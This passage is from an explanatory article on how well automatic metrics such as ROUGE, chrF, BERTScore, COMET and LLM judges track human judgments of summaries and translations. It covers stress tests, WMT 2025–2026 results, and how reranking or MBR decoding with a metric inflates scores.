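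recall = weight of matching pairs in C / words of C in the reference

precision = weight of matching pairs in C / words of C in the candidate

They used the resulting F1 scores to compare a summariser from 2017 with one from 2019 on CNN/DailyMail.

| Words compared | 2017 system | 2019 system | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words (ROUGE-1) | 39.2 | 41.9 | 6.9% |
| Common nouns | 38.0 | 40.9 | 7.6% |
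| Numbers | 22.0 | 26.6 | 20.9% |
| Verb with subject and object | 5.8 | 7.1 | 22.4% |

Deutsch and Roth concluded that the newer system conveyed more of the right information, which the overall ROUGE score could not have shown. The breakdown is more informative than the total, but the 22.4% gain in the tuple score looks large mainly because the score started so low. It rose by 1.3 points, while ROUGE rose by 2.7. Numbers, which they class as topic words, improved almost as much as tuples in relative terms and far more in points.

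The tuple measure has limitations too. It would give full marks to both candidate A, with the wrong fine, and candidate B, with "dangerous" for "unsafe", because neither a figure nor an adjective is the subject or object of a verb. When matching is exact, it penalises any synonym for a verb. Deutsch and Roth did not test the tuple scores against human ratings, and the 2021 version of the study replaced the measure with QAEval.

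### Why matching topics can be enough to rank systems

Defenders of ROUGE can reply that on the TAC data, many automatic metrics correlated above 0.8 with human ratings of whole systems, and that someone who only wants to know which system is better may not care how a metric gets the order right.

Deutsch and Roth tested how well matching topics alone predicts human ratings by recomputing ROUGE from noun phrases and ignoring every other word. This version's correlation with human ratings was 0.79 at the system level, against 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE, and 0.45 against 0.49 for individual summaries. A list of noun phrases contains hardly any statements, so ROUGE's success at ranking those systems is poor evidence that it measures information.

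This is probably because topic and content go together in ordinary output. A summariser that picks unimportant sentences gets the wrong people and places as well as the wrong facts, so a measure of either will detect the problem. The defence therefore holds for data like these, where a measure of topic can stand in for a measure of content. It fails when all the systems mention the right people and places but differ in what they state about them, which becomes more likely as systems improve. The correlation can't be used to tell when this has happened.

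To tell whether a metric responds to topic or content, researchers need texts in which one changes and the other stays the same. More ordinary output doesn't help, because topic and content vary together in it. Researchers instead take a good text, introduce a known fault and check whether the score falls. This is called a perturbation test or stress test.

### Missing and added text

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a broad set of such tests on texts written by people. For summarisation, they used the published summaries of 100 news articles as candidates and ten other human summaries of each article as references. For translation, they took 1,000 German passages that two people had each translated into English, and used one translation as the candidate and the other as the reference. They then cut texts short,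 switched sentences, repeated passages, removed articles such as "the" and added other faults. The metrics included BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, COMET and several other learned metrics. A metric failed a test only if the damaged texts did not score lower on average than the originals, so even a tiny drop counted as a pass.

Many metrics failed when He and colleagues cut off the end of a text, including ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore precision and F1, and COMET-QE and PRISM-QE, which score translations without a reference. BERTScore recall was not among the failures. This is unsurprising given the formulas, because precision hardly penalises a text for being short, and even F1 can rise if the missing sentences matched the references least.

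A paper that reports only recall may overlook padding, whereas precision alone may overlook omissions. BERTScore's recall failed a test in which He et al. submitted the source text itself as the candidate. In summarisation, it probably failed because a full article contains a close match for almost every word of a summary.

Some failures came more from the language model inside a metric than from the metric's formula. MAUVE, a metric for open-ended writing, uses embeddings to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. He et al. replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens. With the default model, GPT-2, the score fell from 0.961 to 0.949 when the random tokens were at the start and to 0.005 when they were at the end. MAUVE uses the embedding of the last token, which in GPT-2 depends mostly on the words just before it. With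 RoBERTa instead, the score fell to 0.1 or below wherever the random tokens were.

Newer metrics can do much better on omissions. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) tested COMETKiwi, which also works without a reference, on 1,850 pairs of English-Greek translations, each with one correct translation and one containing a known error. COMETKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 99.3% of the pairs with an omission and in all of those with an unsupported addition. Its overall accuracy was 94.5%, higher than that of all five general-purpose embedding models in the study, but its accuracy on tense and aspect errors was only 82.7%.

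Only some metrics, therefore, fail to detect missing text, and training can largely fix this. However, these results show only which of two translations scored higher, not by how much. A metric could detect every omission and still deduct far less for a lost sentence than for an invented one, which would matter when scores are averaged over thousands of texts.

### Wrong facts and harmless rewording

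Plain-language summaries, which explain research to people outside the field, are a hard case for metrics that compare wording, because a good summary should not sound like the original. In *APPLS*, Guo, August and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for metrics that score these summaries, mainly from 6,311 biomedical abstracts with human-written plain summaries as references. To make each candidate summary, they selected the abstract's sentences with the highest ROUGE-L scores against the reference, then translated them into German and back to vary the wording.

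They made eleven kinds of change to these candidates, in increasing doses. Eight were harmful:

- deleting sentences
- inserting irrelevant sentences from the same field
- inserting irrelevant sentences from another field
- reordering sentences
- altering numbers
- swapping names or terms for related ones
- replacing verbs with their opposites
- negating sentences

The other three (adding definitions, simplifying sentences and replacing verbs with synonyms) should have done no harm or even helped. Guo and colleagues tested eight automatic metrics, including ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and QAEval. They also tested five simple features of the wording, such as sentence length, and GPT-4 as a judge.

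ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and QAEval scores all fell when sentences were missing or irrelevant ones appeared, but none of the eight automatic metrics detected altered numbers. Guo and colleagues had added between 1 and 5 to the figures, so that a virus that had infected 59 million people was now said to have infected 64 million. This is candidate A's error on a larger scale, and it tests the defence that topic is enough, because the facts change while the topic stays the same.

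Arithmetic explains most of the result for overlap metrics. The candidates averaged 134 words, so one altered figure lowers ROUGE-1 precision by at most 0.75 points out of 100. If the reference leaves the figure out, as plain summaries often do, altering it doesn't change the score. BERTScore had a further problem with verbs, reacting somewhat to synonyms but not to opposites. That may be because words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings.

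Several metrics also penalised improvements. As Guo and colleagues replaced more of a candidate's sentences with simpler versions written by GPT-4, its ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and QAEval scores fell. The scores also fell when the researchers made simple texts more complicated, so the metrics were responding to the change in wording rather than to whether the text became simpler.

Adding definitions of technical terms also lowered scores, although lay readers often need them. This is partly due to the test's references, because a metric that compares a candidate with one reference can hardly reward a helpful definition that the reference lacks. When GPT-4 scored the study's four qualities separately, its scores were sensitive to missing information, factual errors and simpler wording, but less sensitive to sentences in the wrong order.

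### Errors that only context reveals

Most of these faults are visible within a sentence, but in *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) tested faults that may show up only across a document. They damaged translations that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Aya 23 had made from English into French, Spanish and German. For structural damage, they removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences. For subtler damage, they had GPT-4o mini replace a repeated word with a synonym in one place, switch between past tenses or substitute similar conjunctions. These changes were meant to make the document less consistent while keeping each sentence acceptable by itself.

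Dahan and colleagues compared eight metrics: BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, COMET, COMETKiwi, two versions of MetricX-24, and the LLM judge GEMBA-MQM. They scored each document in overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences and averaged the results. Accuracy was the share of documents in which the original scored higher than the damaged version, so guessing would give 50%.

Nearly all the metrics detected structural damage 90% to 100% of the time when they scored one sentence at a time. They were less accurate with longer windows, because the undamaged sentences diluted the fault. For instance, GEMBA-MQM's accuracy on missing sentences fell from about 90% with single sentences to 75% with nine. BERTScore, which uses a reference, seemed far better than the reference-free COMETKiwi at detecting the subtler damage.

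| Damage | BERTScore, 1 sentence | BERTScore, 9 sentences | COMETKiwi, 1 sentence | COMETKiwi, 9 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a repeated word | 79% | 79% | 38% | 58% |
| Switched past tense | 66% | 68% | 32% | 52% |
| Substituted conjunction | 77% | 76% | 34% | 50% |

BERTScore's advantage is suspicious, however, because its accuracy barely changed when it had more context. A single sentence should give no clue that its wording is inconsistent with the rest of the document, so a metric that detected inconsistency should improve with context. Dahan and colleagues found that BERTScore was mostly detecting that the changed words no longer matched the reference. When they replaced a repeated word, the reference contained the original wording 56% of the time and the new wording only 4.5% of the time. The pattern was similar for conjunctions and weaker for tenses.

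COMETKiwi improved with context, but only from below chance to roughly chance. Its 32% on tenses is compatible with its 82.7% on the Greek test, because the Greek test contained actual translation errors, whereas here each new tense was supposed to be valid within its sentence. In a manual check, however, only 54% of the altered sentences from Aya 23 in the tense test were still acceptable on their own, although the main patterns held when Gemini's translations were considered alone. MetricX-24, with a reference, rose from 67% to 74% on tenses and from about 50% to 62% on conjunctions, so it may have made some use of context.

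Dahan and colleagues tested a change that was supposed to do no harm. They split some sentences in two where a comma separated complete clauses, which changed the punctuation and a capital letter but not the meaning. With single-sentence windows, BLEU, chrF and BERTScore still scored the unsplit version higher in 95% to 97% of documents, about as often as they gave lower scores to versions with whole sentences missing.

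## Whether metrics fail as systems improve

Outputs from strong systems may differ only in their phrasing and an occasional wrong figure, the differences that overlap and similarity metrics handle worst. Many researchers have therefore argued that metric scores match human judgments less closely as texts improve. The evidence is mixed, and some of it is hard to interpret because a correlation can fall even when the metric works as well as before.

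### Early evidence from summaries

In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) found that summarisation metrics disagreed strongly with one another in the higher scoring range, where newer systems scored. Researchers had tested most of these metrics on the TAC collections, whose summaries were mostly worse than those systems were writing by 2019. When two metrics rank the same summaries in opposite orders, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Rankel and colleagues (2013) had compared ROUGE with human ratings on the TAC data and found a lower correlation among the best systems.

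Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) cited both results in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* and ran a broader test, using the output of 25 leading systems on CNN/DailyMail. Eleven systems were extractive, meaning they copied sentences from the article, and fourteen were abstractive, meaning they wrote their own. For 100 articles, the researchers divided the reference summary into content units, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which units each system's summary contained. The researchers then measured how well eight metrics agreed with these human scores, first across all the systems and then across smaller and smaller groups of the best ones. They did the same with the older TAC data.

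The results differed between collections. On TAC 2008, and on the 25 newer systems combined, metrics agreed less with human scores as the group shrank, and some correlations were negative for the smallest groups. On TAC 2009, ROUGE-2 correlated negatively with human scores in groups of fewer than 50 systems, but JS-2, which compares how often each bigram occurs in the two texts, stayed reliable. Among the 14 abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2 agreed closely with human scores at every group size. Among the 11 extractive systems, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all agreed better with human scores as the group shrank.

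Bhandari and colleagues did not test these changes for statistical significance because they had so few systems. The negative correlations are the most doubtful. If a metric's true correlation with human ratings were 0.3, the correlation in a sample of six systems would still be negative about three times in ten.

ROUGE-2 ranked good abstractive systems well and good extractive systems well, and failed only when both kinds were in the same ranking, so high quality alone doesn't explain the failure. One possible cause is a slight bias towards copied sentences, which would do no harm within either group but would produce wrong rankings across the two groups when the systems' real differences were smaller than the bias.

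Two studies from 2022 found that metrics were biased towards some kinds of text. *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, by Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, analysed metrics for translation, summarisation and image captioning. Most overrated machine-written text relative to human-written text, especially the metrics that used references. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, by Goyal, Li and Durrett, compared summaries from GPT-3, an early large language model, with those from systems trained on a summarisation dataset. People overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but ROUGE and similar metrics scored them lower. Unlike GPT-3, the trained systems had learned to imitate the style of the dataset's references, so a metric that rewards resemblance to those references was bound to favour them.

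In this case better systems did lead to worse evaluation, but the cause was a change in writing style. A better system that still wrote like the references would probably have scored well.

### Two reasons why a correlation can fall

Suppose that a metric's score *m* depends on the human score *h* like this:

m = a + b × h + e

Here *b* is the number of points the metric moves when the human score moves by one, and *e* is random error. Writing σₕ for the standard deviation of the human scores and σₑ for that of the errors, the metric's correlation with people is

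r = b × σₕ / √(b² × σₕ² + σₑ²)

As texts improve, the correlation may fall because *b* falls, meaning that the metric is less sensitive to differences among good texts than among bad ones. The correlation may also fall because σₕ falls, meaning that the texts are now all about equally good. This is called range restriction, and it lowers the correlation of every imperfect metric, even one whose errors are no bigger than before.

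| Texts | Human scores | Metric scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 26, 34, 54, 86 | 0.97 |
| All good, same metric | 86, 88, 90, 92 | 92, 82, 84, 98 | 0.35 |
| All good, insensitive metric | 70, 80, 90, 100 | 91, 79, 79, 91 | 0 |

In the top two rows, the metric is always wrong by exactly 6 points. That error hardly matters when the human scores are 20 points apart, but it scrambles the order when they are 2 points apart. In the bottom row, the human scores are spread five times as widely as in the middle row, and the metric still has no relation to them.

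Range restriction is a real problem for anyone choosing among the texts in the middle row, where the text with the second-highest metric score is the one that people liked least. An insensitive metric needs replacing, but one that suffers only from range restriction can still work with harder test material, on which systems differ more, or with more test material, since averaging reduces random error. Range restriction also can't explain why a metric reliably scores the worse system higher, as ROUGE did with GPT-3, because it moves a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse its sign.

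Bhandari and colleagues selected the systems that humans scored highest, which restricted the range of scores in their test. Some loss of agreement was inevitable with that restriction, so the cases where ROUGE's agreement held steady or improved are more surprising.

### Translations without major errors

Very good machine translations are now common. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) looked at eight sets of WMT translations from 2022 and 2023 in which annotators had marked errors under MQM, a scheme that deducts points for each error. Between 19% and 63% of the translations in each set had no errors, and more than half had no major ones.

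Their main results come from 5,520 English-to-German translations of whole paragraphs. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each metric and the human scores, first across all translations and then among translations of the same source, averaged over the sources. Finally, they kept only the sources whose translations were all free of major errors. This left less data, so they also drew ten random samples of the same size from the full set. The figures in the first two columns come from those samples.

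| Metric | All translations pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| BERTScore | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.134 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MaTESe | 0.593 | 0.341 | 0.254 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

xCOMET-XL and MaTESe are learned metrics that also predict where the errors are, and GEMBA-MQM asks GPT-4 to list them.

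For most metrics, the correlation had already dropped between the first column and the second, before any selection for quality. A metric can do well on pooled data partly by detecting which sources are hard to translate, but this doesn't help it choose between two translations of the same source. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that training causes the problem, because most learned metrics are trained to score one translation at a time and never to compare alternatives. BLEU, which is not trained, did better on translations of the same source.

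Every metric fell from the second column to the third, which is the comparison relevant to improving systems. Agrawal and colleagues point out that most of the remaining translations had lost fewer than five points and that many had the same score, so range restriction must explain some of the fall. It can't explain all of it, because COMET, xCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM all started at 0.46 and were compared with the same human scores, so a narrower range should have lowered all three by about the same amount. They fell to 0.202, 0.250 and 0.368, respectively.

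If range restriction caused all of GEMBA-MQM's fall, COMET's correlation should also have ended at about 0.37, and something else must have caused nearly two-thirds of COMET's actual fall. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes straight-line relationships and these are rank correlations.

How metrics handle ties may be part of that other cause. Annotators give two translations the same score when they find nothing wrong with either. GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe can do the same because they calculate their scores from lists of errors. Their correlations fell by 20% and 26%, the smallest proportional falls among the fourteen metrics in the comparison. COMET gives almost every translation a slightly different score, so it loses agreement with annotators whenever they scored translations equally. These small differences don't matter to someone choosing between two flawless translations, but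 Agrawal and colleagues warn that they could give some systems an artificial advantage. This would happen if the differences consistently favoured one system.

They also tested, without using correlation, whether metrics gave flawless translations a top score, meaning at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine of fifteen metrics did not, including BLEU, chrF and COMET. The test is strict, because a metric that gave 0.9 to every flawless translation and less to all the others would fail it despite separating them perfectly. xCOMET-XL and MetricX were usually right when they gave a top score, but they missed many flawless translations. MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM recognised more of the flawless translations but also gave top scores to more faulty ones. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance of precision and recall in all three language pairs from 2023, but it often gave full marks to GPT-4's own translations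 when annotators had found errors in them.

Some users care more about whether a translation contains any errors than about how it ranks, because they can use an error-free translation without checking it. WMT26, the 2026 edition of the conference, made this a separate task that tested whether metrics could identify error-free segments.

### Whether people can rank good texts

These comparisons treat human scores as correct, but people also find good texts harder to judge. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared errors marked by WMT's annotators with those marked by highly skilled professional translators. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators marked, but the WMT annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked. Two automatic systems, xCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA-MQM, caught between 33% and 44% of the errors that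 the professionals marked. These figures don't count false alarms, so they don't show that the automatic systems were better than the WMT annotators. But when a metric rightly deducts points for an error that an annotator missed, its measured agreement with people goes down.

Tencent's Hunyuan team measured how much human scores vary in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its translation models. Ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale from 0 to 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If all this variation was random and the true quality of the translations had a standard deviation of 20 points, a perfect metric would have a correlation of 0.79 with one annotator's scores. If true quality had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation would be 0.31. The highest possible correlation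 is probably higher than these estimates, because some annotators are stricter than others and a strict annotator can still rank texts correctly.

The team also measured how often each annotator preferred the better of two translations of the same source, using expert-revised scores to determine which was better. The annotators averaged 54.7%, while TransRubric, Tencent's own LLM judge, reached 59.9%. The experts had started from the annotators' scores, which should have given the annotators an advantage. When translations are this close in quality, a metric's low agreement with one annotator is weak evidence against the metric.

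LLM judges are still not as good as people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) used translations from WMT 2025 that people had annotated twice. On a scale where 1 means identical markings, the overlap was 0.45 between the two human rounds and about 0.30 between people and LLMs.

### The surprise of 2025

chrF and BERTScore came near the top at the segment level at WMT in 2025, when many of the systems were large language models, according to Lavie and colleagues' averages for the fourteen language pairs that had references. This counts against the idea that crude metrics are the first to fail as systems improve.

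| Metric | Kind | Ranking systems | Scoring segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Semantic similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Surface overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Semantic similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
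| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Learned, sees only the candidate | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The figures for systems are soft pairwise accuracies. The figures for segments are the share of pairs of translations of the same source for which the metric and the annotator agreed on which translation was better, or agreed that the two were tied. The scoring software sets how small a difference in the metric's scores counts as a tie.

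Two control metrics help to interpret the segment scores. Sentinel-src uses only the source, so it gives every translation of a source the same score and is right only when the annotator also recorded a tie. It scored 0.193, so annotators tied about 19% of pairs. A metric that ordered pairs at random and never tied them would be right on half of the rest and score about 0.40. chrF's lead over GPT-4.1 is therefore fairly large for this scale, but even chrF is not far above that random baseline. Sentinel-cand uses neither the source nor a reference, so it can't measure whether a translation is accurate, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1.

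Claude 4 scored below random guessing on individual segments, although it was one of the best at ranking systems. This is probably because LLM judges give coarse scores, so two translations often tie. If a judge gives both translations 85 and the annotator gives them 82 and 88, the judge gets no credit for the pair. The judge's average scores over hundreds of segments can still separate the systems. If so, part of the LLM judges' poor result comes from how the measure treats ties rather than from poor judgment.

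Access to a human reference translation also mattered. chrF and BERTScore used one, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did not. TASER, a judge that runs on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, was tested both ways. It scored 0.499 on segments without the reference and 0.549 with it, almost the same as chrF. Much of chrF's advantage over the LLM judges may therefore have come from the reference, and little from its method of counting characters.

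Besides the difficult source texts, Lavie and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for the change from earlier years. The segments were whole paragraphs, each language pair had fewer of them, and both the language pairs and the quality of the translations were more varied. Most of these changes widen the range of quality, which would favour a crude metric that can detect large differences.

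The choice of texts for human rating may have helped chrF. People rated only the half of the source texts that systems had translated most differently, and the organisers used chrF to measure the difference. This gave chrF a wide spread of scores, the opposite of range restriction. Lavie and colleagues do not list this possibility among their explanations.

The overlap metrics don't appear to have done well by detecting severe failures, such as output in the wrong language or script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. In English-to-Serbian, where some systems had used the wrong alphabet, chrF reached an F1 of only 17%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for a second human annotator.

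The organisers also found that replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy barely changed their system-ranking results. Leaving out translation systems that developers might have tuned to a metric raised COMET-22's score from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's stayed at about 0.79. The learned metrics therefore did poorly partly because of the systems they were scoring.

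*North Small Translate* (2026), from the language-model developer Cohere, draws a stronger conclusion from the 2025 results, that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. The results support changing the metric used to rank systems, but the 2025 score-prediction comparison did not include xCOMET, and MetricX-25 did better than GPT-4.1 on individual segments.

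### When systems overtake the reference

An analysis by Lavie and colleagues shows one way that progress makes some metrics worse. In several language pairs, including English-to-Icelandic and English-to-Estonian, annotators ranked the human reference above every system. In English-to-Russian, English-to-Chinese and Czech-to-German, the reference ranked near the middle, which means that annotators ranked many systems above the text that metrics were comparing them with.

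Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's accuracy at ranking systems in the two groups. With the weaker references, accuracy fell by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.148 for BERTScore. It fell by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which uses no reference, and rose by more than 0.15 for several smaller LLM judges. Range restriction can't explain this pattern, because a narrower range of quality would have lowered the LLM judges' accuracy too. Each group had only a few language pairs, and the groups differ in more than their references, but a contrast this large is hard to explain without the difference in references.

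Reference-based metrics reward a candidate for being close to the reference. Moving closer usually improves a candidate while the reference is better than every candidate, but may make it worse once it is better than the reference. A system that corrects a clumsy phrase in the reference loses credit for the correction, just as GPT-3 lost credit for writing better summaries than those in the dataset. The same system can therefore be easy to score on one dataset and hard to score on another, depending on how good it is compared with the references.

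Even with good references, the gap between two systems' scores must be larger than researchers often assume before it is likely to be meaningful. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, but the gap must reach 3 points before there is an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the corresponding gaps are 1.5 and 6.1 points. A one-point gain in BLEU may therefore be statistically reliable but too small for people to notice.

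### The results of 2026

LLM judges led at both levels in 2026. Tencent's report reprints some results from this year's evaluation task, averaged over eight priority language pairs.

| Metric | Ranking systems | Scoring segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
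| COMETKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Both LLM judges worked without references. They led by a wide margin on segments, and BERTScore, one of the best metrics in 2025, was well behind. Nearly everything about the test had changed since 2025, so these results don't show that LLM judges overtook overlap metrics within a year.

The segment measure is now the Pearson correlation between the metric's score differences and the annotator's, calculated over pairs of translations that the annotator saw on the same screen. A judge that gives both translations 85 when the annotator gives them 82 and 88 is only slightly wrong on this measure, whereas in 2025 it got no credit. The change may therefore have removed a disadvantage that LLM judges had because their scores were coarse.

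WMT also showed annotators three translations at once instead of one, which should make small differences easier to see. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), written before the results came out, described the effect of this change as unknown. Garland and Berger had entered an LLM judge, which they designed so that its decisions about error-free segments would not depend heavily on an exact cut-off score, because a cut-off that worked on the 2025 data might not suit the new ratings.

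The references changed too. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, whereas the 2026 references were machine translations that people had corrected or that software had assembled and selected. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the assembled ones, which averaged 75.8 out of 100 when annotators scored them alongside the competing translations. They ranked thirteenth of 44 systems, or twentieth when the average gave each document equal weight, while human translation from scratch came first.

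chrF nevertheless scored 0.890 at ranking systems, only 0.034 behind the best judge. That seems to conflict with the 2025 finding about weak references, but the eight language pairs include Northern Sámi and Icelandic, for which systems probably still differ a great deal in quality. Where the differences are large, an imperfect reference is good enough to put systems in roughly the right order.

The organisers' findings paper is subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. WMT had planned to include two families of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, as baselines, but Tencent's selection leaves both out. Only one judge in that selection runs on an open general-purpose model, Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 0.510 on segments, below chrF, so running on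 an open LLM does not by itself make a judge competitive.

LLM judges can rank the best systems differently, as earlier metrics did in Peyrard's study. Tencent scored dozens of translation systems with TransRubric and with a version of GEMBA, another LLM judge, and averaged the results over four benchmarks. The same four systems scored highest with both judges, but in opposite orders.

| System, in reasoning mode | TransRubric | GEMBA |
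|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |

GEMBA's scores for the four systems are within 0.6 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance. TransRubric puts DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost two points ahead, but it averages marks from two models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself. Both metrics still separate out weak systems, placing Gemma4-E2B, a small open model, more than 20 points below all four.

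## When systems are tuned to the score

Developers use metrics to produce text as well as to evaluate it. They may train a system on a metric's scores, or have it write many candidates and keep the one that scores highest. The metric's score can then rise without any gain in quality, even if its scores previously agreed well with human ratings.

In the DUC challenge, a competition for summarisation systems, teams tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human ratings hardly improved. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) cites this finding from a 2008 report by Conroy and Dang.

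Chaganty and colleagues also had people check 1,455 different answers from question-answering systems, and the results show how much room there is for such tuning. Of the 1,100 correct answers, 74% had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. Rewording one of these to resemble the reference would raise its score without making it more correct.

### Choosing among many candidates

A language model can translate the same sentence in many ways. Greedy decoding produces only one translation by taking the most probable token at each step. Two other methods use a metric to choose among several candidates.

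Reranking relies on quality estimation, which means scoring a translation without a reference:

1. The system writes *n* candidate translations of the source.
2. A reference-free metric, such as COMETKiwi, scores each candidate against the source.
3. The system outputs the candidate with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. A new text has no human reference, so the candidates stand in for one:

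1. The system writes *n* candidates, y₁ to yₙ.
2. The metric *m* scores every candidate against every other, as if the other were the reference.
3. The system averages each candidate's scores and outputs the candidate with the highest average:

chosen candidate = the yᵢ with the largest (1/n) × Σⱼ m(yᵢ, yⱼ)

With 128 candidates, this takes about 16,000 comparisons. The system then picks the candidate that most resembles the rest, according to the metric. This rules out odd translations but favours mistakes that many candidates share. Suppose a system translates the Acme story and 80 of its 128 candidates wrongly give the fine as 9 million euros. A candidate with that error then matches more of the others than a correct one does.

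### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose two candidates both have a true quality of 80, and the metric is equally likely to score each one 6 points too high or 6 points too low. There are four equally likely outcomes.

| First candidate's score | Second candidate's score | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 86 | 74 | 86 |
| 74 | 86 | 86 |
| 74 | 74 | 74 |

Each candidate's score averages 80, which is its true quality, so the metric has no bias. But the winner's score averages 83. A developer who compared reranking with greedy decoding would see a 3-point gain that doesn't exist. A longer test set wouldn't help, because selection favours positive errors in every sentence, so the errors don't cancel out. With 128 equally good candidates and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the winner's score would be about 16 points too high.

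Candidates usually do differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, then

real share of the gain = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If candidate quality and the metric's error both have a standard deviation of 6 points, half of the gain in score from reranking is a real gain in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 2 points and that of the error stays at 6, only a tenth of the gain is real. Reranking with the same metric is therefore less useful, and its results more misleading, when a system's candidates are all about equally good.

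A second metric can score the winner fairly only if its errors are unrelated to the first metric's. Learned metrics often have similar designs and training data, so they are likely to share errors.

### How people rated the winners

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) measured this effect in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each source segment and used various metrics to choose among them. These are some of the average scores over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the others.

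| How the translation was chosen | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Every metric gave its best score to the translations selected using that metric. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL also gave each other's selections better scores than greedy translations, while chrF scored both sets much lower than the greedy translations. A good paraphrase also lowers chrF, so the drop doesn't prove that the translations were worse.

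The human ratings are better evidence, and they come from raters who marked errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by a single metric were not generally better than greedy ones. Some were significantly worse, including MetricX's choices for Chinese to English, which other learned metrics had scored as significantly better. Single-metric selection often improved fluency in German and English output but reduced accuracy in most language pairs. In one example, the greedy translation of a Chinese sentence correctly said that a seller had not yet shipped an item. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both gave higher scores to a version that said the item was out of stock.

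Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from fluency and style, which newer models already handle well. They tested only one translation model, with one rater per translation. Their explanation still fits the formula above, in which the share of the gain that is real shrinks as candidates become equally good.

When Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, people rated the results significantly better than greedy translations. The formula predicts this if the metrics make partly different errors, because averaging reduces the error variance.

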